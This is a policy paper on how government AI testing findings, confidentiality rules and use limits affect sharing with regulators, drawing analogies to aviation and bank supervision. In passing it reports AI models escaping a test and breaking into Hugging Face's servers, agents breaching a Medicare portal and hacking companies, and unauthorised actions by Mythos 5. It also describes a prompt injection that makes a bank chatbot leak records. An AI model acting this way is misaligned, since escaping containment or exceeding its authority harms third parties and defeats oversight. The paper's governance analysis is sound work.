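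Labs can also let an outside evaluator publish its findings. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They published a long analysis, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts, on the same day as OpenAI's own report, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy about AI testing. OpenAI had a strong interest in openness because the victim was another company. It might be less willing to publish a fault that only its own testers had noticed.

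### The British institute's arrangements

The terms of the British arrangements are also hard to find. Anthropic and OpenAI have given the AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. The institute says this voluntary work is meant to inform governments about risks and help developers improve security, but it does not say who else in the British government may see the results.

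The government also has wider memoranda with some labs. The one with OpenAI is not legally binding, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*, and one with Anthropic covers public services, start-ups and research on AI's risks. Even if the institute's testing arrangements are not legally binding either, it may not be free to pass on what it learns, because English law can impose a duty of confidence on anyone who accepts information knowing it is confidential, even without a contract.

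A British regulator may not know that a finding exists. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government may have good commercial reasons for this, since confirming a test could reveal a lab's upcoming product launch, but those reasons are weaker when the MHRA asks in private.

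Information requests have not helped much so far. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport (2025) refused a request for its agreements with a list of companies including Anthropic, saying that answering would cost too much. That department does not run the institute, so we can infer little from its refusal about how the institute's own department would treat a narrower request.

### The president's order and the unpublished framework

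Executive Order 14409 contains the only published wording on what the government may do with a model it receives through the new federal channel. Under the order, labs are to provide access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". The use requirements would govern what officials may do with the model, and the nondisclosure requirements would govern whom they may tell. The White House left the agencies to define both in the framework they were to write.

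A framework might let the Treasury send the OCC a summary of findings for use in bank examinations, or it might restrict all findings to the people who ran the test. The order's clause covers access to models and does not mention findings. A nondisclosure rule would presumably also cover what the testers learned, since keeping a model secret would offer little protection if officials could describe its weaknesses to anyone.

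The order preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. If the FTC is entitled to demand documents from a lab, the lab cannot cite the order to refuse. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a regulator that received nothing could not sue for the results.

The White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The administration planned to give details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*.

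Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* describes some of the framework's contents, citing people briefed at White House meetings. During the review, the government would limit which employees could reach a model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who had access. Various officials would take part, rather than one office or agency. The account neither mentions nor rules out a bank examiner or a device reviewer. If a lab could see the logs, it might find them reassuring, because they would show whether an official from a regulator had used the model.

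The White House also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public release, which would make the findings more useful to most regulators. The framework excludes open models, but findings about those should be the easiest to share because nobody needs permission to test them.

Efforts to obtain the text have failed so far. The non-profit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for it in August and sued them on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). One of them, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, soon produced 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page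 document entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government gave three grounds for withholding the framework: national security, a separate secrecy statute, and the privacy of internal advice. The national-security exemption applies only to classified information, which seems to conflict with what the official said in August. Perhaps the government classified the text later, or the official was wrong. The government also withheld emails naming the "trusted partners" that may use models early, partly because the names came from labs' confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds.

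The separate statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. With some exceptions, it also bars regulators from using that information to take enforcement action against companies' lawful activities. If labs share some of their material under this Act, limits on its use may already apply when the government receives it. The unpublished framework might specify how far those limits extend.

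More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). There are reasonable arguments for keeping parts of it secret. For example, a description of how the government stores unreleased models could help someone steal them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepted that some technical detail should stay classified but proposed publishing yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, for how long and with what outcome. A regulator could then at least tell whether reviews were taking place.

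None of these arguments is a reason to withhold the framework from the OCC. Exemptions from public disclosure don't stop one agency from showing another a document in confidence, and seven pages would be enough for the OCC's lawyers to decide whether to ask for findings. The text also matters to British regulators. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and British regulators would lose any findings that access might have produced.

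### The halt to CAISI's reports

Even if an agreement lets a testing body publish its results, officials can decide against publication. Gizmodo reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials behind the June 2026 pause in CAISI's public reports. The *Wall Street Journal* linked the decision to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing. None of these reported reasons concerned the terms of the labs' agreements.

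The pause has continued since the framework was written. CAISI has posted assessments of some Chinese models, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A lab that agreed to show its model to Commerce Department scientists might reasonably wonder who now reads the results. A regulator would also want to know, because it has to work out whose permission to seek.

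The pause applies only to public reports, so it would not prevent a confidential memo to the FDA. It matters more to authorities that relied on those reports, such as a state consumer office or a foreign data protection authority, because they have no standing invitation to CAISI's tests and are unlikely to receive the memo.

### Freedom of information and trade secrets

When an agreement does not cover sharing, federal law determines much of what CAISI may do. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives people a right to request government records, but federal agencies cannot use it to get records from each other, so the OCC would have to ask CAISI outside FOIA. State attorneys general and foreign regulators can file requests, but the NSA and other intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments under FOIA.

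Once CAISI or the OCC holds a finding, a journalist or competitor can request it under FOIA. The Act's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone outside government. In a 2019 case about food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A written promise of confidentiality in the testing agreement therefore strengthens a lab's case that the exemption applies. If CAISI sent the finding to the OCC, both agencies would have to be ready to defend withholding it.

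The exemption fits a lab's description of its filters, which plainly came from the lab, better than it fits a score that CAISI calculated from its own test. The score may not count as coming from the lab, even though the lab supplied the model. In 2010 a federal appeals court ordered the Federal Reserve to disclose details of emergency loans, partly because the Fed had generated the information itself by making the loans. A requester could argue by analogy that CAISI generates its own scores. The lab would reply that a score reveals what its secret model can do, and it is hard to predict which argument would win.

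Congress has closed this gap for one type of contract, the cooperative research and development agreement, under which a federal laboratory and a company do joint research. The law forbids the laboratory to disclose the company's confidential information. It also lets the laboratory withhold results of the joint work for up to five years if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them, which would cover many of CAISI's scores.

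It is unknown whether the frontier agreements take this form. NIST called the 2024 versions memoranda of understanding, and the ARIA agreement relies on NIST's general research powers instead. A lab would probably welcome the extra protection, but a regulator should be more wary of it because the ban on disclosing the company's information has no stated exception for other agencies.

FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. That requirement comes mainly from the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authorisation. An employee who breaks the Act can be fined and imprisoned for up to a year, and must lose their job. Emailing an FDA reviewer a table showing how often a model gave the wrong dose seems fairly low-risk for a CAISI scientist, particularly if CAISI wrote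 the questions. Before attaching the lab's description of its filters, the scientist would want to know exactly which law authorised sending it.

She has no obvious general authority to rely on. A federal statute on government paperwork lets agencies share information they gather from the public, and it extends the original agency's secrecy duties and penalties to the recipient's staff. But it mainly covers cases where an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, and CAISI has announced agreements with only five labs. The scientist could argue that helping the FDA is part of her official duties, but a cautious lawyer would still tell her to get the lab's consent.

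Consent is the most practical way to pass on findings that a lab is willing to share. If the testing agreement names the FDA as a recipient and describes what it may receive, the scientist does not have to guess whether the Trade Secrets Act allows the email. Consent cannot override classification, and a lab can refuse. But asking for it takes little extra effort when the parties are already negotiating, as CAISI and the labs were before May 2026. They may have agreed to such a clause then, but outsiders cannot tell.

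The table sets out what is known about each instrument.

| Instrument | Is the text public? | Recipients | Purposes | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA data transfer agreement | Yes | NIST, its contractors and other participating companies; anyone, once NIST publishes | Research on risks and impacts; not oversight or certification | NIST may publish anonymised answers and results, with no company review |
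| CAISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024 (since renegotiated) | No | Feedback to the two labs, in collaboration with the British institute; others unknown | Safety research and testing; use by regulators unknown | Terms unknown |
| CAISI's agreements as of May 2026 | No | Evaluators from across government may take part; rights of sector regulators unknown | National-security testing and voluntary product improvements; use by regulators unknown | Terms unknown; officials paused public reports in June 2026 |
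| UK AI Security Institute's arrangements | No | Unknown beyond the institute and the lab | Informing governments and improving developers' security; use by regulators unknown | Terms unknown; the institute publishes some results |
| Access framework under Executive Order 14409 | The order is; the framework is not | Reportedly various federal officials; access for sector regulators unknown | Assessing hacking ability and choosing trusted partners; use limits unknown | Hacking benchmarks classified; other terms unknown |

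## What deters labs from granting access, and which protections answer it

Most findings can reach a regulator only if the lab agrees, so anyone designing a route for them needs to know why a lab might refuse. The "chilling effect" that officials often mention covers several different worries, and a protection that removes one may do nothing about another. For instance, a promise not to fine a lab does not stop a competitor from obtaining its test results.

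### Matching each fear to a protection

| What the lab fears | Protection that addresses it | What the public gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator punishes the lab because of a finding | Use limit | Some violations go unpunished because the regulator cannot prove them any other way |
| A rival learns how the model works | Named recipients, onward-sharing rule, secure viewing | Fewer specialists can check the finding |
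| A journalist or competitor requests the record | Exemption from public-records law | Outsiders cannot judge whether the regulator acted on a warning |
| A plaintiff obtains the finding in a lawsuit | Bar on its use as evidence, or privilege non-waiver | Injured people lose evidence and may have to pay for their own tests |
| The test or its result delays a release | Fixed testing period, with follow-up after release | Testers do less, and some faults come to light only once people are using the model |
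| A foreign government sees the finding | Lab's consent before it crosses a border | Foreign regulators do not learn of faults in products sold to their own citizens |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main obstacles to deeper testing: leaks and the staff time that safeguards take up. An evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and design, and one who works for several labs could carry knowledge between them without meaning to. The paper's suggested remedies include accounts that expire, logs of who opened what, and reading rooms on the lab's premises. Findings shared with an OCC examiner would seldom need this much protection, since she needs the result and the test conditions but not the model. The exception is a finding that includes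 a working attack.

Delay is a reasonable worry when testing time is so short. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sending a finished finding to a regulator uses none of that time, but the lab may worry about what the regulator will ask for next. In June 2026, OpenAI limited a release at the Trump administration's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

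Labs' fear of lawsuits has probably grown. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. A use limit that binds only regulators does not protect a lab from discovery. Congress could bar plaintiffs from using any test finding, but that would weaken the lawsuits the administration wants to rely on. A narrower law could protect the testing body's report while leaving the lab's own records open to discovery.

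### A simple model of the lab's decision

A lab has reason to grant access when

B + R > E + L

where B is the benefit of the test, such as faults that the lab can fix before customers meet them, and R is the cost of refusing, such as lost goodwill or a legal penalty. E is the expected cost of enforcement and L the expected cost of leaks. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. E should include only the enforcement that the test makes more likely. If a regulator would have discovered the fault anyway, the test adds nothing to E, and it may even reduce it by giving the lab time to make a repair.

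The figures in this example are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The test is worth 4 to the lab, and refusing would cost it 2. With no protection, the lab sees a 20% chance that a finding will lead to enforcement costing 30, so the expected cost of enforcement, E, is 6. It sees a 5% chance of a leak costing 40, so the expected cost of a leak, L, is 2. A use limit cuts the chance of enforcement to 5%. Some risk remains because the regulator might still find the same fault using its own powers. Under compulsory access, a legal penalty raises the cost of refusing to 12.

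| Invented case | B | R | E | L | Comparison | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 against 8 | Refuses |
| Use limit | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 6 against 3.5 | Grants access |
| Compulsory access, no use limit | 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 16 against 8 | Grants access |

Compulsion comes out well ahead here, partly because access in the model is all or nothing. In practice the lab also chooses how much to show. Suppose that handing over the version without safeguards would be worth another 1 to the lab but would raise the chance of enforcement by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 3. If the law is vague about versions, withholding this one might risk a penalty of only 0.5. The lab would then gain 1.5 by handing it over, including the avoided penalty, which is less than the expected loss of 3, so it would withhold the version. With a use limit that cut the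 added risk by three-quarters, as in the table, the expected loss would fall to 0.75 and the lab would hand it over. A use limit can therefore be worth having even where the law compels access.

Whether the lab grants access without protection also depends heavily on the assumed 20% chance of enforcement. If the lab put that chance below about 13%, it would grant access anyway, and a use limit would leave the public worse off because it would bring no extra access. Nobody outside the labs knows the real figure, and it probably differs between a lab with a large consumer business and one that sells mainly to companies.

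### When Washington asked to test first

In September 2026 the American company Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving Britain's AISI early access, for reasons that apparently had nothing to do with regulators. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Only a set of American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access.

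On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That claim seems inconsistent with AISI's earlier record of testing models before release.

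Anthropic appears to have complied. It reportedly submitted neither Mythos 5.1 nor Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI's response is less clear. It launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day, and press reports suggested that AISI would not get them, but OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A month later, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its cyber range before OpenAI released the model.

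Nothing shows that Anthropic withheld the next version to punish AISI for an embarrassing finding, although AISI had published its account of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions about a month earlier, on 4 August. The American request is a simpler explanation. Anthropic also later investigated the same behaviour and published its results in October alongside an independent report, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains.

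The episode is good evidence that a testing body without legal powers can lose access within weeks. But the cause was pressure from a government, not fear of a regulator, so no British use limit would have helped. If offending Washington had added 5 to the downside of granting access for the lab in the table, the lab would have compared 6 with 8.5 and refused even with the use limit in place. Washington's influence also extends beyond testing. The labs reportedly needed its approval for their lists of early-access partners, although officials called the arrangement voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*).

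### Whether fear of regulators has deterred any lab

There appears to be no public evidence that a lab has refused or narrowed a test because a sector regulator might see the result. Charnock and colleagues do not include enforcement among the main obstacles they list. The closest concern they mention is embarrassment if worrying behaviour became public. They also list regulators among those whose trust a lab can gain by allowing deeper tests.

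This absence is weak reassurance, however, because sector regulators have received so few findings that labs have had little to react to. A lab that turned down a test for fear of a fine would also have good reason to give a different explanation, such as a busy release schedule.

How labs report incidents offers mixed, indirect evidence of what deters them from granting access. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test only after nearly two months, when a newspaper asked. OpenAI later apologised, saying it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. OpenAI's explanation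 seems to point more to caution about the facts than to fear of a penalty, though the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

Anthropic reported itself to the government after a model it was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether the law required it to. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and began to investigate. Other labs could conclude that any report brings trouble, or only that an incomplete one does.

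American officials seem to think that fear of regulatory action deters labs from disclosing incidents. In October the White House's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately. By mid-November it was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly argued that existing standards for taking action could discourage companies from sharing information. Emergent is a software company and relies on one unnamed official, so its account deserves caution. Even if accurate, the account is evidence of what officials believe about labs, not of how labs have behaved. Limiting regulatory liability would also leave private plaintiffs free to sue.

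### Use limits in reporting cyber threats

Congress has already tried to overcome a similar reluctance among companies that discover hackers in their networks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets these companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as a method of defeating a security control, and gives them some protection from lawsuits and public-records requests. Regulators can use the shared information to inform new rules about cybersecurity. For example, a bank supervisor could learn of a weakness at one bank and write a rule for all banks, but could not use the shared indicator to fine the first bank. This limit on enforcement may already cover some of what labs give the government.

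The Act would cover only some AI findings. A document with hidden instructions that cause a bank's chatbot to disclose records might well count as a threat indicator, but a model that recommends the wrong dose of a painkiller would not, because no attack is involved.

The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026)). Long-term renewal has stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown. Information a company shared before a lapse stays protected, but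 a lab deciding what to share next month cannot count on the Act's protection. It would do better to write the use limit into its testing agreement as well.

*Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports warnings from industry groups and federal officials that a lapse in the law could discourage sharing. Companies that benefit from a protection can be expected to say they need it, and nobody seems to have published figures on how much sharing fell during the 2025 lapse. Better evidence points to other causes of reduced sharing. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022. The loss of one large contributor explained part of the fall. The legal protections did not change during that period, so although they may be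 necessary for sharing, they were plainly not enough to maintain it.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The agency must pass reports to the federal bodies responsible for the sector, such as the Treasury for banks, but regulators generally may not take enforcement action using information obtained solely through such a report. The report is also inadmissible in court, although the company's ordinary records remain open to discovery.

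A company that stays silent loses this protection. The agency can subpoena the company and may send what it obtains that way to a regulator for use in enforcement. This arrangement is clever because it gives companies a reason to report while still allowing punishment. But the duty to report takes effect only through a detailed rule, which the agency postponed completing from 2025 to 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the arrangement works. In November, Trump's task force was still discussing how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

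### What aviation learned about protected reports

Aviation has a longer record of such protections. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR Part 193, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can promise to keep voluntarily submitted safety information out of public view. It must first find that disclosure would discourage people from submitting the information and that receiving it helps safety. The FAA may share the information with other agencies that have safety or security duties if they agree to protect it. It may also disclose the information in some other cases, such as to correct a dangerous condition that remains unfixed or to support a criminal investigation.

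Part 193 addresses the fear of publicity. The best-known rule addressing the fear of punishment covers the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, controllers and mechanics report their own mistakes. The FAA set up the system in 1975 and had NASA take over receiving the reports the next year, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it usually waives the penalty for a pilot who made an honest mistake and reported it within ten days.

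Some evidence suggests that such protection raises reporting. In Denmark, air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before a 2001 law protected them from punishment and about 980 in the year after. The same law also made it an offence not to report, so we cannot tell how much of the rise came from the protection. In another case, fear reduced participation. The pilots' reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed in 2008 after the union and the company failed to agree on protections against discipline.

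This evidence applies to labs only loosely. A pilot who drifts off course at night may be the only person who knows, so the FAA depends on her to report it. A testing body with access to a model sees the fault for itself. A pilot also risks her career, while a lab is a company with lawyers and can treat a fine as a business cost.

The FAA's programme for companies is a closer comparison. Airlines that disclose their own violations and fix them can generally avoid a civil penalty. This protection is meant to encourage honesty, but in one serious case it helped an airline and an FAA official leave passengers at risk. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had flown 46 aircraft without required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure but let the airline keep flying uninspected aircraft. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and Southwest eventually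 paid $7.5 million.

### The argument over separating testers from enforcers

People who want testers kept apart from enforcers can point to NASA's role. Testers learn more when a lab's engineers speak freely, for example about which filter they trust least or which test they decided to skip. Engineers who thought their remarks would reach the FTC would say less or bring a lawyer to the meeting. Testers would then know less about where to look, and every agency that relies on them would receive poorer findings. Researchers who expect to appear as witnesses also have to document their work for a court, which takes time from a test that may last only four days.

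Others argue that a public body should not withhold evidence of harm. If a child died after a chatbot recommended double the safe dose, and it emerged that a government institute had known of the error for six months, few people would excuse the institute because the lab had been candid. The institute works for the public, and the lab gains from the government's attention to its product. Secrecy can also suit the testers, who may want to keep a good relationship with the lab or avoid questions about their own conduct. The Southwest case shows that this worry is realistic.

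Each argument seems right about a different kind of information. The case for separation is strongest for what people say in confidence and weakest for what the tester observes. A regulator needs to know that the model gives the wrong dose, which questions produced the error, and which version the testers used. It rarely needs to know which engineer admitted that the team had rushed. A testing body could keep its notes of conversations confidential and pass on its observations. Engineers would still be somewhat less candid, because their remarks may lead the tester to a fault that is then reported.

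### A finding as a lead but not as proof

A common compromise would let a regulator open an inquiry because of a finding but not use the finding to prove a violation. This works well when the regulator can repeat the test on the product in use, as with the meal planner. The bank's supervisor could likewise have the bank run similar documents through its help desk and record the results, which would be better proof than the original finding.

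The compromise works less well for safeguards-off tests, which a regulator usually cannot repeat. It can also fail if the lab repairs the model before the inquiry begins. The repair protects future customers, but the regulator may then be unable to show what happened to earlier ones. Requiring labs to keep old model versions and logs would help. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. It also proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly, alongside wider reporting duties and independent investigations.

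The compromise may reassure labs less than it seems to, because much of the cost of enforcement comes from the inquiry. In the invented example, suppose the compromise cut the chance of enforcement from 20% to 12%, a smaller reduction than a full use limit would bring. The expected cost of enforcement and leaks would be $5.6 million, against a benefit of $6 million, so the lab would narrowly agree to the test. Another half a million dollars in expected legal fees would make it refuse.

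A use limit for AI findings should specify that a regulator may rely on any evidence it gathers with its own powers, even if the finding led it to that evidence. Otherwise, a lab's lawyers could argue that everything the regulator discovers after reading a finding is tainted by it. American courts apply a similar rule when prosecutors compel a witness to testify under immunity, and the prosecutors must then show that their evidence came from an independent source. A regulator that accepted this rule would often be worse off than if it had never seen the finding. The 2022 Act's ban on using reports "to regulate" leaves some doubt about whether merely opening an inquiry counts as regulating.

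The ban should also apply only to penalties, not to corrective action. If a finding shows that a product is recommending a dangerous dose, the MHRA should be able to warn patients or demand a correction that day, and decide later whether it can prove a violation. Those steps would still cost the lab money, so the ban would not completely remove the fear of enforcement. But a use limit that delayed the warning would sacrifice too much patient safety, particularly when there is so little evidence that labs would refuse testing without it.

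## What bank supervision shows about sharing confidential findings

American bank supervisors have shared confidential findings with one another for decades, generally without promising the bank that the recipient won't punish it. They can do this because a bank cannot refuse an examination. Federal law (*12 USC 1820*) requires full on-site examinations, normally every 12 months, and a bank that kept examiners out would risk losing its deposit insurance. AI labs can refuse tests, so a voluntary scheme cannot copy the whole arrangement. But many of the rules about who may pass a document to whom could still work, and following a single finding shows which ones.

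### The examiner's letter

Suppose an examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York finds that hidden instructions in an uploaded document make a bank's help-desk chatbot disclose customer records. The bank has a New York charter, belongs to the Federal Reserve System and runs a branch in London. The examiner describes the fault in a letter to the bank.

That letter is confidential supervisory information (CSI). The Fed's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (12 CFR Part 261, eCFR) define CSI as nonpublic information covered by FOIA's exemption for bank examinations, including whatever the Fed creates or obtains through supervision and anything derived from it. If the bank's board minutes mention the letter, that part of the minutes is CSI too. The log of the chatbot's conversations in the bank's own files is not CSI, although the examiner's copy is. A customer suing the bank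 could therefore demand the bank's log through ordinary discovery. To get the letter, she would have to persuade the Fed's General Counsel that her need for it outweighs the need for confidentiality.

The letter remains the property of the Federal Reserve Board, whoever holds it. Recipients may use it only for authorised purposes, and they need the General Counsel's written permission for any disclosure the regulation doesn't already allow. Anyone who receives a subpoena for the letter must tell the General Counsel, and must decline to produce it unless the Fed agrees or a federal court orders disclosure after giving the Fed a chance to object.

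The bank may show the letter to its own staff, affiliates, lawyers and auditors. It may also show the letter to the chatbot's supplier if the supplier needs it for its contracted work and agrees in writing to keep it confidential. But if the supplier built the chatbot on a lab's model, the lab may have no contract with the bank, and Part 261 doesn't clearly let the bank tell the lab. The lab could therefore be the last to see the finding, even though it is best placed to repair the model.

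### To another federal agency

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) would want the letter because it insures the bank's deposits and supervises other banks that may use the same chatbot. Part 261 lets the Fed send CSI to the FDIC, the OCC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and state bank supervisors for legitimate supervisory or regulatory purposes, "with or without a request", so the FDIC can receive a finding it had no reason to ask for. The regional Reserve Bank can send the letter itself, without waiting for the Board in Washington.

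The FDIC may use the letter to question other banks. Part 261, the Fed's own regulation, does not stop the FDIC from relying on the letter in an enforcement case, although the Fed may attach conditions when it shares. The U.S. Code's *Interagency data sharing* section requires the FDIC to notify the Fed in writing before disclosing the letter to a third party, and to let the Fed oppose or limit the disclosure. Part 261 is stricter and requires the Fed's permission. Neither rule keeps the letter from an authorised committee of Congress.

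The FTC would have a harder time. Suppose it is investigating whether the lab misled customers about the model's security. Because the FTC is not on the Fed's list, it must write to the Fed's General Counsel, identify the information it wants, explain why it cannot get it from the bank or another source, state its legal purpose and promise not to pass the information on. These requirements are reasonable, but the FTC would struggle to identify the information it needs if it didn't know the letter existed.

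The CFPB's rules, in eCFR's *Confidential Information*, are a partial solution because they let the CFPB give another agency a summary of confidential information when the two need to confer about something relevant to that agency's powers. The FTC would learn enough from a short call about a chatbot that leaks records to write a proper request. The CFPB can also negotiate standing terms with an agency that expects to request information often.

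The CFPB must give its examination reports, in draft and final form, to federal and state agencies with jurisdiction over the bank, provided they offer reasonable assurances of confidentiality. An AI testing body could adopt a similar duty to share serious findings, so that a busy official could not neglect to pass them on.

### To a state supervisor and a foreign authority

Under the same provision that covers the FDIC, the Fed can send the letter to New York's Department of Financial Services, which the state has also chosen to receive reports from AI labs. The department may use the finding to supervise the bank, but state agencies, too, must notify the Fed before passing it on.

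A journalist might then request the letter under New York's public-records law. The CFPB's rules cover this situation in more detail than the Fed's. A state agency holding a CFPB document should inform the CFPB's General Counsel, tell the requester that the document belongs to the CFPB, and claim any legal exemptions the CFPB requests. The state agency may still obey a valid court order. Federal ownership gives the federal agency a chance to argue that the document should stay confidential, but a state court may disagree.

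Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, has a reason to want the letter because the bank has a London branch. The U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors* provision allows American bank supervisors to share information with a foreign counterpart if doing so is appropriate and will not prejudice U.S. interests. Where necessary, they must first obtain a promise of confidentiality. The Fed's version of the rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors*, adds that the disclosure must serve bank supervision or regulation. The FDIC's rule, in eCFR's *Disclosure of supervisory information to foreign supervisors*, is almost identical.

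Only bank supervisors can use this route. Britain's data protection authority, the ICO, would have to send the Fed a written request like the FTC's, even if the leaked records belonged to British customers.

US law also protects findings that foreign supervisors send to American ones. If the PRA sends the Fed a finding under a memorandum of understanding or an established procedure, and states in good faith that publishing it would break British law, nobody can use FOIA to obtain it from the Fed. Congress can still see it. An AI testing body that receives findings from abroad would benefit from the same rule, because foreign institutes will hesitate to send material that the tested lab's American competitors could obtain through FOIA.

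### Keeping privilege when a document moves

The bank also gave the examiner a memo from its lawyer on whether it had to notify customers. Attorney-client privilege normally keeps such a memo out of a lawsuit. But most American courts hold that a company loses the privilege against everyone else if it voluntarily gives a privileged document to the government, so the customers' lawyers could demand the memo.

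Congress has removed that danger for banks. Under subsection (x) of *12 USC 1828*, giving information to a bank supervisor in the course of supervision does not waive privilege against anyone except that supervisor. Whether a bank must hand over privileged documents in the first place is a separate dispute. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that it need not.

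A second provision of the U.S. Code, section 1821(t), protects the memo when the Fed passes it on. The Fed doesn't waive privilege by giving a document to another federal agency, including another federal bank supervisor. The section doesn't list state and foreign authorities. It states that this omission doesn't imply a waiver, but leaves the courts to decide whether there is one. A careful Fed lawyer would probably ask the bank to send the memo to New York and London itself, because section 1828(x) covers documents that a bank sends directly to state and foreign bank supervisors.

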